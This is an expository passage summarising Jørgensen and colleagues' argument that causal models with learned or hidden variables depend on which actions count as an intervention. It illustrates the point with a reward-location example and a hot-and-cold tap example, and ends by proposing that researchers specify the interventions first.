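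Another rule accepts only the simplest action that sets the variable to the chosen value. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine someone who can go to one of six places. Two of the three places on the left bring a reward, as does one of the three on the right. A model that records only the side predicts a reward two times in three on the left. This is correct if the simplest way of going left is to go to a random place on the left. If the simplest way is the shortest walk, the prediction is false, because the person always goes to the nearest place on the left, which brings no reward. Whether the experiment refutes the model therefore depends on the measure of simplicity, which has to come from outside the model.

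Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that scientists can rely on their usual unwritten conventions when an algorithm has learned the variables, or when a language model proposes experiments that a human carries out.

Jørgensen and colleagues' argument also applies to hidden variables. They show that even if a representation meets all the conditions for identifiability and its model correctly describes every intervention in the data, the model can still fail for other actions. Its validity therefore requires an assumption about everything that people might do to the system. For example, a model of hot and cold flow learned from two-handled taps predicts that reducing the hot flow leaves the cold flow unchanged. This is correct when someone turns the hot handle, but not when a plumber partly closes the main valve, which reduces both flows.

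They therefore suggest dropping the search for a single true set of hidden variables. A researcher would instead choose a set of interventions, say which actions count as each one, and look for a representation whose model predicts the interventions' effects. Many representations can meet this requirement, including a constant one, so she would also need to say what else she wants from the variables.
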